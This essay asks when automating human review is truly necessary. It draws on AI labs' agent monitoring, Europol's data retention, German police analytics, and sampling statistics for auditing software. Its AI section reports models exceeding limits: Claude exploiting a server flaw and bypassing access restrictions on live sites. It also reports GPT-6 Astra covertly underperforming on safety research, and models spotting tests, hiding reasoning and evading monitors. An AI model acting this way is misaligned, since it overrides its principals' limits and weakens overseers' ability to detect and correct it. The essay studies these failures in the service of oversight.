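The labs have automated the most judgment at the third stage, where they use monitors. A monitor is an automated system that watches an AI model's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flags problems. AINews reports that by March 2026 OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs by coding agents inside the company. It reviewed the full record of each run, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), within 30 minutes of the run ending. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that people had to review. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local set-ups.

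If the total was 20 million runs, people looked at about one in 20,000. OpenAI presents the low rate partly as an advantage, because its employees' conversations with the agents stay private unless something looks wrong.

The company has since put more automation between the agent and the person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers:

1. Probes, which are small programs trained to recognise warning signs in a model's internal activity
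2. A model that reviews the record
3. An agent that investigates
4. A further automated investigation

People respond after that. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning training run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

These layers mostly sort. But if an automated investigator can close an alert by itself, it has decided the case.

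Anthropic has also dealt with a problem by limiting what its agents can do. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

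Turning off the internet connection removes a class of actions that somebody would otherwise have to judge, without adding any review. It works even when the monitor is poor, provided the connection really is off. The drawback is that Anthropic can't see how Claude behaves on the live web, where many customers use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly relies on sandboxes to contain models during research.

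### What the monitors miss

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about a failure that its monitors mostly missed. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it for help with safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as making models more capable. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

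Astra did more than a third less of the work, which is a large difference. It would still be hard to spot in any single record, because an agent that gives up for no good reason looks much like one that has tried and failed. OpenAI could measure the gap only by comparing many tasks. A monitor that judges each run separately will probably keep missing failures of this kind, however good it is at recognising dangerous commands.

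OpenAI had already disclosed in its September overview that Astra could underperform in tests without being caught, and could sometimes sabotage a task without alerting the monitors. That evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, whereas the November finding came from the model's ordinary research work. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and argued that the model would have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

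Monitors also depend on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less useful as evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

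OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to the newsletter Transformer.

The most promising substitute is to examine a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers have turned towards this work partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses the team's tools in some of its monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

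This weakens the premise that the machine judges well enough, and it makes a limit such as Anthropic's more attractive, because cutting off the internet doesn't depend on anyone understanding what the model was thinking. It doesn't show that people would do better than the monitors, since people reading the same records would also lose the written reasoning, and they would get tired.

Outsiders have found weaknesses too, among them Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

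### Testing before release

Labs test models before release with fixed sets of problems, simulated work and deliberate attacks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as separate methods, each with its own gaps. Software increasingly runs the audits. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a tool that automatically examines a model's behaviour in invented scenarios. One update added 70 scenarios. The blog also reports an experiment in which Anthropic's pre-release checks caught a model that the company had trained to sabotage it openly. That result is reassuring, though a model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

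Anthropic has replaced one human test with an automated system after comparing the two. It had been paying hundreds of outside participants in a bug bounty programme to look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all the participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

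This is good evidence, because Anthropic wrote down the standard before it had the results, and the standard was people's actual performance. But Anthropic evaluated its own work, and the comparison covered only one kind of safeguard. Hundreds of outsiders may also think of attacks next year that a system tuned on this year's attacks would miss, which is a reason to continue a smaller bounty as a check on the automated system.

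OpenAI says it now has a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees can use it. This sounds like the firmest rule at this stage, but the September overview leaves out who judges the results and whether anyone can overrule them.

In July 2026, limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's evaluations had not caught, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Sheahan had warned in January, in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), that some failures would appear only in real use. Her method also relies on automation: a model reads users' reactions to find out what went wrong, so the human judgment comes from users, who mostly don't know they are supplying it.

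Tests can also become less informative as models become more capable. Transformer reports that Astra often recognised when it was being evaluated, and that Apollo Research concluded this made its tests of the model less useful. Tests that people design by hand have the same problem.

Results from automated tests need careful interpretation for a similar reason. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be right. But the same overview reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which would also reduce the number of flags. Having people read a few hundred unflagged runs from each model would help separate the two explanations.

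### Who decides on release?

People still decide whether to release a model at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the company's leaders make the decision after an internal safety group advises them, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision that year to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a dangerous level of capability.

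A lab makes few release decisions, so it can't cite a backlog as a reason to automate them. But the people who approve a release cannot read 54,000 test runs. They read summaries, and software chose or scored much of what the summaries contain. Their review is more than a formality because they can still ask for more tests or refuse to release the model, but they can't consider a problem that no test or monitor detected.

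It is also unclear how far the policies bind the labs. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also says the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote alongside the policy is weaker and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

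Amodei's defence has some merit, because a rule written for last year's models may not suit this year's. But a commitment is most useful when the company would rather not keep it, and a flexible one doesn't bind the company then. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in August 2026. He expects any leading lab to adjust a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the model seems harmless. He writes that he takes the documents seriously but no longer literally.

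Calvin's point about internal use is more worrying, because the failures that made OpenAI pause access in July happened during such use. A model can write code, run experiments and reach sensitive systems for months before anyone is asked to approve its release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. As of September 2026, this was an intention rather than a commitment. The company treated a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify its practices. Its disclosure of model misbehaviour is also voluntary. It published six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

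Lab leaders sometimes halt work on a model. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and was holding back a larger run because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Pausing such a run is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that human judgment still has some influence at the top of the company. It is weaker evidence of what the same people would do if a competitor were a month ahead.

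### Would people alone have covered less?

Labs can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that without monitors almost nobody would be watching. At ten minutes each, reading 20 million agent runs would occupy about 2,500 people for a year. At the same rate, one person could read the 1,000 conversations that OpenAI's monitor sent to people in about six weeks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same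 four incidents again and nothing else as serious. At a minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would have taken about 6,000 people a year, and without automation Anthropic would never have looked at most of them.

Automation did less well in an earlier part of the same investigation. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation group.

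Reading 141,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken about 18 people a year. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that, but it would have been far too slow for a prompt disclosure, so an automated search was reasonable. Treating its result as complete was riskier. A person who had first checked the list of tests that had internet access might have found the missing set without reading any transcripts.

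OpenAI has offered one direct comparison between people and its monitor. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with others they hadn't. This is evidence that the monitor adds something, but it wasn't a demanding test, because the employees were only reporting what they happened to notice while doing their jobs. When Astra did poor work on safety research, however, staff noticed a pattern that the monitors mostly missed.

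So the labs are almost certainly right about coverage. It is still unclear how many problems the monitors miss in the material they cover. The labs could help answer this by reporting, for each stage, how many items software examined, how many reached a person, how long that person spent on them, and how many alerts turned out to be real. OpenAI already audits some of its internal traffic, and could publish how often its auditors find a problem in runs that the monitor had passed.

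Such audits have a limit when problems are rare. If auditors spent 500 hours reading 3,000 unflagged runs, at ten minutes each, and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as one in a thousand, or 20,000 among 20 million runs. To learn more, a lab would have to plant known problems in the records and publish how many its monitors caught and how many its people caught when they read the same runs.

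## Does each use of the argument make the next harder to refuse?

If a lab found that its monitors missed too much, it could in principle give the checking back to people. But by then its agents might be producing far more work, and the engineers who used to read it might have left. Critics of automation fear a general ratchet, in which acting on the necessity claim once makes the next claim more convincing and the step already taken harder to reverse.

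### What would count as evidence?

Growth alone is not evidence of a ratchet. Police hold much more digital evidence than they did 20 years ago because people carry phones, and they would hold it whatever software they had bought. An agency may also extend a system simply because it works. To show a ratchet, one has to show that the earlier step made the later one easier for some other reason. Four signs would point that way:

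- The volume of material rises because of the automation.
- Human review capacity shrinks.
- The system acquires uses that nobody proposed when it was introduced.
- Reversal is rare, or costs much more than never having started.

The claim that automation is necessary can become true after the software is bought, if the volume of material rises and staff are cut. Suppose a police unit has enough reviewers to read half of what it receives. It buys software, starts collecting twice as much, and lets half of the reviewers go. Before the purchase, the unit could have read everything by doubling its staff. Now the remaining staff can read only an eighth of the material, so the unit would need eight times as many. Its chief can truthfully say that people cannot do the work, but this is largely because the unit bought the software.

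The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), where he tries to explain why the American federal government grew so much in the twentieth century. By conventional measures, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, which publishes the book. Higgs argued that the government took on new powers in each war or depression and later gave up only some of them. His test compares the government's size after a crisis with the size it would have reached at its old growth rate. For example, a budget of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 116 after five years. If a war pushes the budget to 200 and it falls back to 130 by the end of those five years, the ratchet effect is the difference between 130 and 116, or 14.

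Higgs accepted the usual explanation, that officials and beneficiaries resist closing a programme, but he put more weight on what the public learns. He argued that people who have lived under wartime controls see that elections are still held and the predicted disasters haven't happened, so they accept powers they would once have opposed. He also argued that governments in a crisis prefer methods that hide the cost, such as drafting soldiers instead of paying enough to attract them. Automated review has a similar attraction, because reviewers' wages appear in a budget and the errors of unreviewed software mostly don't.

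The weak point in Higgs's test is its reliance on the old rate of growth, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the crisis. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Perhaps American government would have grown anyway. The problem is worse for information overload because backlogs, unlike wars, usually don't end, so there may be no return to normal to measure.

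The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops studied a related idea, function creep, the expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" to what a data-processing system is properly there to do. On this definition, a series of small extensions can turn a system into a different kind of system without anybody deciding that it should, and people use the term to demand the debate that did not take place.

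Koops links function creep to ratchets and slippery slopes, but his definition doesn't require the change to be hard to undo. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that he and others wrongly treat creep as an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If the essay is right, new uses of a system are weak evidence of a ratchet, and the better test is whether anyone can remove them.

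### Europol's unsorted data

Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, analyses data that national police forces send it but doesn't run its own investigations. Its 2016 rules allowed it to process data only about people with a clear link to crime, such as suspects and witnesses, so it had to sort the people in each dataset into categories. The datasets had become too large to sort when they arrived, and Europol kept many of them unsorted, sometimes for years. Privacy-web, citing the *Guardian*, puts the agency's store at four petabytes or more, about 4% of what Axon held for American police in early 2024.

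The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, opened an inquiry in April 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol responded by moving the unsorted data to a separate, secure environment, which reduced the risk that officers would use or share it. The EDPS did not think this was enough to comply with the law. On 3 January 2022 it ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and old ones within 12 months, and to erase whatever it had not sorted by then.

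The two sides agreed about the overload. The EDPS (2022) explained that the volume made immediate sorting impossible, and it gave Europol longer to sort the backlog because of its size. But it concluded that the volume justified a delay of some months, not keeping everything. It believed this delay would let Europol extract any critical data.

Europol replied that the order would harm its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets" for national police, according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, called the potential risk "huge". These objections concern the value of the data and could be correct even if Europol had plenty of time to sort it. Someone who looks irrelevant in one investigation may matter in another, but that reasoning would justify keeping data on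 anyone.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, changed the law on 8 June, five months after the order. Two transitional provisions gave Europol a new period to sort the data it already held. They also let it keep using older data about people outside the permitted categories to support ongoing criminal investigations. *General Court* (Wahl, 2023) explains that the member states could authorise this retroactively. The new rules took effect about six months before the supervisor's deadline for the backlog, so Europol never had to show that it could sort it in time.

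On 16 September 2022 the supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the two provisions. According to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, the supervisor argued that they legalised the storage after the fact, undermined legal certainty for the people concerned and threatened its own independence. The court dismissed the case in September 2023 without ruling on these arguments, because the supervisor, like any company or private person, had to show that the law directly concerned it and had not done so. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the General Court in Case T-578/22* (2023), the rules that the supervisor enforces had changed but its powers to enforce them had not, and its administrative order could not affect legislation.

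An adviser to the Court of Justice disagreed in May 2025. Riehle (2025), in *AG*, reports that he thought the supervisor had shown convincingly how the provisions could affect its legal position, and that its important function should not be restricted without good reason. The Court did not follow him and rejected the appeal in November 2026. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reports that the Court saw the supervisor as having a limited mandate and not being a constitutional body. The litigation had lasted more than four years, but Alexandersson (2026), a critic of the ruling, notes in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the Court did not decide whether the provisions are lawful or whether Europol's use of the data respects fundamental rights.

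*With greater power comes no extra accountability* (Bellaert, 2026) describes how Europol's powers have kept growing in the meantime. The 2022 law also allowed Europol to exchange personal data with private companies to combat terrorism, extremism and online child abuse. A 2025 law requires member states to supply information when they take part in Europol's operational task forces. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed extending cooperation with companies to every kind of crime Europol deals with, and requiring member states to give a new cross-checking service "any data" related to those crimes. The Commission also wants to widen Europol's use of a system for searching national police databases. That system is not yet in operation, so its success can't be the reason for expanding it.

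The campaign group Statewatch says the Commission's new Europol proposal would let the agency collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether the data is relevant. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) quotes the Commission's aim to "eliminate the need for manual handling of data", and reports that the proposal describes existing safeguards as "administrative burdens". In 2022 the volume of data was an argument for keeping it unsorted, and four years later the Commission is arguing for more data and less human handling of it. The Parliament and the Council may still change the proposal.

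The remaining rules are also difficult to enforce. Former officials told journalists in May 2026 that Europol had run "shadow systems" outside its main computer network for years, and in July the campaign group Front-Lex asked the supervisor to ban any processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026).

Europol is a strong example of a reversal that failed. Its independent supervisor ordered it to erase data it had no right to keep, and legislators changed the law before the main deadline. The order was hard to carry out because Europol already had the data and police were using some of it. If the supervisor had stopped the practice in 2019, fewer investigations would have depended on it. The case doesn't show that automation caused the growth in Europol's data, since national police were sending larger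 datasets anyway. There is also no evidence that Europol had cut its human analysts.

### German police analysis since 2023

The German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on automated police analysis is a second test, because it limited the power before most states had adopted it. *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil rights organisation behind the original case, describes what followed. Police in three states have used platforms based on Palantir's Gotham program under laws that GFF has challenged.

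| State | Platform | Law | Constitutional complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | hessenDATA | Amended in 2023, after the ruling | Filed in June 2024; pending in mid-2026 |
| Bavaria | VeRA | Allows automated analysis under Article 61a of the police law | Filed in July 2025; pending in mid-2026 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | DAR | Extensively amended in late 2025 | Filed in October 2022; the Court declined to hear it in February 2026 |

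Saxony-Anhalt and Baden-Württemberg drafted their own laws in 2025. In April 2026 the federal justice ministry proposed allowing automated analysis in criminal investigations, and the interior ministry proposed new powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police.

GFF argues that Hesse's new law still leaves essential rules to the police, and that Bavaria's exposes people who have given no cause for an investigation. As the complainant, GFF naturally reads the 2023 ruling strictly. The Court refused to hear the case from North Rhine-Westphalia, so the police there can go on using Gotham, but the refusal doesn't settle whether that state's amended law is constitutional.

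These powers continued to spread after the ruling, which did not forbid them outright. The Court set out what a lawful version would require, and several legislatures began drafting one. Replacing a broad law with a narrower one is a partial reversal, even if the software stays the same. If the Court upholds the new laws because they restrict the data and methods enough, German police will have less freedom than Hesse's police had in 2022, though more forces will have the software.

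The treatment of Hesse and Hamburg in 2023 is better evidence of a ratchet. Although both laws failed for much the same reasons, the Court struck down Hamburg's at once and gave Hesse more than seven months to replace its own. Hamburg had never used its power, but Hesse's police were already using their platform, and GFF gives this as the reason for the extra time. The extension was sensible, because switching off a working system during investigations can do harm, but it also made it easier for the state already using its power to continue.

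According to GFF, the Bavarian police used VeRA for at least a year without any legal basis. By the time legislators considered whether to allow such a system, the police already had one, so refusing would in effect have meant taking it away.

It is harder to show that one state's adoption led to the next. Legislators in Saxony-Anhalt could point to Hesse and Bavaria, where the police had the software and no obvious serious harm had followed, which is the kind of learning Higgs described. But Cowen's objection applies here too. Police in every state face the same growth in data, and might have asked for the same software even if Hesse had never bought it. Politics can also explain a good deal. In 2024 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, wanted the federal interior ministry to revise its decision on a federal version of VeRA, and they were in government by the time the ministry made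 its proposals in 2026.

### Steps that people reversed

Some uses of automation have been reversed or limited. YouTube brought back human reviewers within months in 2020, after its software had removed too many videos that broke no rules. Police in Anchorage dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. In 2022 the Court of Justice cut the time governments may keep air passengers' records from five years to six months, unless objective evidence connects a passenger with terrorism or serious crime. Governments have been slow to change their laws to comply.

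These cases rule out the strongest version of the ratchet, in which automation is never reversed. They also suggest that reversal is easier while people are still available and able to do the work. YouTube had sent its reviewers home but could call them back, and Anchorage's officers could still write their own reports after three months with the software. Going back would have been much harder for a company that had dismissed its reviewers, or for a force whose younger officers had never written a report without the software.

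The passenger ruling succeeded where the Europol order failed partly because it came from the Court of Justice, which can decide what EU legislation permits. The Europol order came from a supervisor, and legislators can override a supervisor's orders. It also mattered that a Belgian human rights organisation had challenged its national law, which led the Belgian court to put questions to the Court of Justice. Somebody whose data Europol holds might be able to bring a similar case, but most such people don't know that their names are in a dataset.

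Nobody knows how common reversals are. Statewatch and GFF follow the expansion of police powers because they oppose it, and a police department that lets a software contract lapse has little reason to announce it. A count would take every system that a group of agencies bought in a given year and check five years later how many they had dropped, kept or extended. Without one, a list of expansions can't establish that they are the rule.

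### Which mechanisms have support?

The best-supported mechanism is that agencies start using data or software before they have permission. At Europol and in Bavaria, the police had already kept the data or used the software when legislators decided on the rules. Refusing then meant disrupting current investigations, whereas refusing earlier would not have. An agency that starts without clear legal authority may therefore strengthen its case for getting it, even if no one acts in bad faith.

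Widening use is also well documented, but it is weaker evidence that each use of the argument makes the next harder to refuse. The Commission's 2026 proposal for Europol goes far beyond what legislators allowed in 2016, but each extension also had ordinary causes, such as new crimes and governments that wanted stronger policing.

There is less evidence from the police cases that automation itself creates the volume. Mandatory data-sharing with an automated Europol service would be a clear example if it became law. For now, the scanning of online files is the better example, since Amazon's software sent in more than a million reports of suspected child abuse, nearly all of them wrong.

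The main evidence for shrinking human capacity comes from Meta, which cut its outside moderators as its models took over. The Europol dispute and the German laws provide no such evidence, and the German unit that checks air passengers had a few more staff in 2026 than in 2025. Losing reviewers' skills could have the same effect as losing the reviewers, but researchers have barely measured this skill loss for AI. None of these cases shows whether the public has become more willing to accept automated judgment, which was central to Higgs's explanation. Finding out would require surveying the same people before and after a system was introduced.

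### Do AI labs fit the pattern?

AI labs fit the pattern best on volume, because automation produces the material that needs review. Seized phones would be full of messages even if police had no software, but AI-written code exists only because developers automated the writing. The more code agents produce, the smaller the share engineers can read, and the stronger the case for having another model review it.

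Anthropic's automatic approval also spread quickly, going from a trial in Claude Code to the planned default in most of its Claude apps within about seven months. But Anthropic had evidence for the change, because its automated reviewer stopped many more dangerous commands than its testers did. Extending a tool because it did better than people in tests is different from extending it because earlier uses made refusal harder, even when the steps come within months of each other.

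The labs have also reversed some decisions, even when this seriously disrupted their work. Anthropic cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet, and OpenAI paused the training of a major model for two weeks. Both measures restricted what the AI could do, but neither returned a judgment to people, and the labs have not published enough about their staffing to show whether they still could. Much of the monitoring has no earlier human process to return to, because no human team ever read tens of millions of agent runs.

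Restoring human approval may get harder once agents deal with other organisations' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared environments where each organisation has to work within common rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company can quickly reintroduce human approval for its own agents. But if its suppliers' agents expect an answer within seconds, the delay may lose it business, and it can't make its suppliers slow down.

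## How can one test whether human review is infeasible?

An organisation that automated a judgment years ago can find out what it would take to give the work back to people, and one that is thinking of automating can find out whether it has to. Both can follow the same procedure:

1. Name the decision that the review supports, and say what each kind of mistake costs.
2. Count the items that need the decision in a given period, leaving out duplicates.
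3. Draw a random sample of the items and time reviewers while they judge it properly.
4. Work out how many staff the whole load needs and what they cost.
5. Ask whether every item needs review.
6. Have people, the software, and people using the software judge the same items, and compare their mistakes.
7. Set a date to do all this again.

Steps 2 to 4 put measured numbers into the inequality V × L ≤ C. The decision comes first because it determines how much review is enough.

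### A day of police video

Los Angeles officers record about 8,000 interactions a day. Suppose their department wants to find every instance of misconduct in that footage. If it misses one, a violent officer may stay on patrol, and if it accuses the wrong person, it may end a career. Reviewers therefore have to watch with some care, say for 15 minutes per recording:

8,000 × 15 minutes = 2,000 hours a day

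If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the department needs about 334 on duty. The department has officers working every day of the year, but each reviewer works 220 days, so it would have to employ about 550. At $60 per productive hour, review would cost about $44 million a year.

Only the 8,000 is a reported figure, and it dates from 2023. The 15 minutes, six hours, 220 days, $60 and one recording per interaction are all assumptions. The 15 minutes matters most, because the department would need 1,334 reviewers at an hour per recording but only 112 at five minutes.

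Timing reviewers on a random sample removes most of that uncertainty. Suppose they take 15 minutes on average over 100 recordings, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes because a few recordings are very long. The 95% range for the true average is then about 11 to 19 minutes, which means the department would need between 250 and 420 reviewers. Timing 400 recordings would narrow this to between 290 and 380, and would take only 100 hours. The department should also have some reviewers watch the same recordings at double speed. If they find as much as they do at normal speed, the department has been requiring a more thorough review than it needs.

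A large city could hire 334 reviewers, so full review would be feasible, though very expensive. It may also be unnecessary. If the department only wants to know how often officers explain the reason for a stop, it can watch a random 1% of the recordings. That is 80 recordings a day, or 20 hours of review, which would require four reviewers and cost about $440,000 a year on the same assumptions.

### How large must the sample be?

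The size of the sample depends on how rare the errors are, and hardly at all on how many items there are. Suppose software labels the recordings, and people check 300 of its labels at random and find no mistakes. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The department can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, if reviewers check n items and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the police example.

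| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Reviewer hours, at 15 minutes each | Days, at 80 items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 | 38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 | 375 |

An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 80 wrong labels a day. A one-in-10,000 failure would happen nearly 300 times a year, and four reviewers would need more than a year to rule it out. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many documents in a collection meet some criterion. When a sample contains no matches, the service cautiously reports an upper limit of at least 1% instead of zero.

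The rule of three also depends on what went into the sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for tests of AI models: the sample must be large enough, its items must resemble those the model will meet in use, and the result must hold beyond the particular items tested. A police department would break the second condition if it sampled only the day shift. Reviewers must also be able to recognise errors. If they overlook half of them, finding none in 300 items puts the true error rate below 2%, not 1%.

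Showing that a system has improved takes more evidence than ruling out a high error rate. Suppose a developer says that a model used to do something harmful once in 1,000 prompts and now does it half as often. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts with no harmful response would be 77% as likely at the old rate as at the new one, so it barely supports the claim. For rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that a bad system is much more likely to fail than a good one. In an invented example, a test elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One trial without harm then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm. However, it is hard to know that a test separates the two so well.

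Reviewers who check the running total every day and stop as soon as it looks good can be misled by a chance result, and each check adds to that risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that accounts for repeated checks. Testers keep updating an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure they haven't seen, and stop once the bound falls below a limit they chose beforehand. The method limits the risk of stopping too early, provided the test inputs are drawn at random from those the system will receive in use.

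### What a sample can't do for one person

Reviewing a 1% sample of recordings measures how often the software is wrong, but it doesn't show which of the unsampled labels are wrong. If a man says that an officer hit him, the department can't answer him by pointing out that its software is right 99% of the time. Somebody has to watch his recording, listen to his account and have the power to act on it. The same goes for an officer whom the software has wrongly flagged.

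A department that makes decisions about people therefore needs to review cases on request as well as at random. If 40 people a day asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the department would need ten more hours of review a day, which would require two more reviewers. The total would then be six, far fewer than 334. Real hearings would take much longer than 15 minutes, but at two hours each the department would still need only 18 reviewers in total.

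The department would still need the random sample, because requests reveal only some of the errors.

### Comparing people, software and both

In step 6, the department gives the same randomly chosen recordings to reviewers, to the software, and to reviewers who can see what the software found. Experts who have seen none of those answers decide which are correct. Studies of document review in lawsuits found that changing who supplied the correct answers could matter more than changing who did the reviewing. The department then counts missed misconduct and false accusations separately, and times the reviewers who use the software, since reading its output also takes time.

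The software's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many people it will replace. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study done at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers. The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from an audit of patient records. For example, the systems had to judge whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also stated its confidence, which a hospital could use to decide which answers to send to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But for people and software together to reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

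If those shares applied to the police recordings, the first system would need 131 reviewers and the second 99. They probably wouldn't apply, and 76% is a low target, since it leaves nearly one audit in four wrong. The procedure is still a good model. Chatrath and colleagues choose the rule that meets the target with the least human review, then test it unchanged on cases they kept back. Without that test, a rule can look good merely because it fits the cases used to choose it. The procedure also requires an assumption about the clinicians' accuracy, and a hospital that assumes they never err will underestimate how much review it needs.

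Another method is to start with people reviewing everything and then measure how much they can safely stop reviewing. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested this on questions about financial reports. One program wrote an answer and another scored it. If the score was too low, the first program tried again, and if it ran out of attempts, the question went to an expert. Before the system went into use, experts judged a sample of the answers that had passed. Cho and Sun used those judgments to test many combinations of passing score and number of attempts, and approved only those with strong evidence that fewer than 5% of their answers would be wrong.

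As the experts judged more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, based on whether an answer kept getting high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. The expert judgments were therefore worth the effort, but people still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions.

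Testing many rules at once requires more evidence for each. If a company tests a single rule, 59 answers without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. If it tests 20 and keeps the best, one may pass by luck. The simplest correction requires 117 error-free answers for each rule.

### Using people to correct an AI judge

Software is more useful when the department only needs an average, because people can correct its bias. Suppose an AI judge examines all 8,000 recordings from one day and reports that officers explained the stop in 70% of them. People label a random 300 of the same recordings. On those 300, the AI's figure is 72% and the people's is 62%, so the AI seems to be about ten points too generous. The corrected estimate is

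70% + (62% − 72%) = 60%

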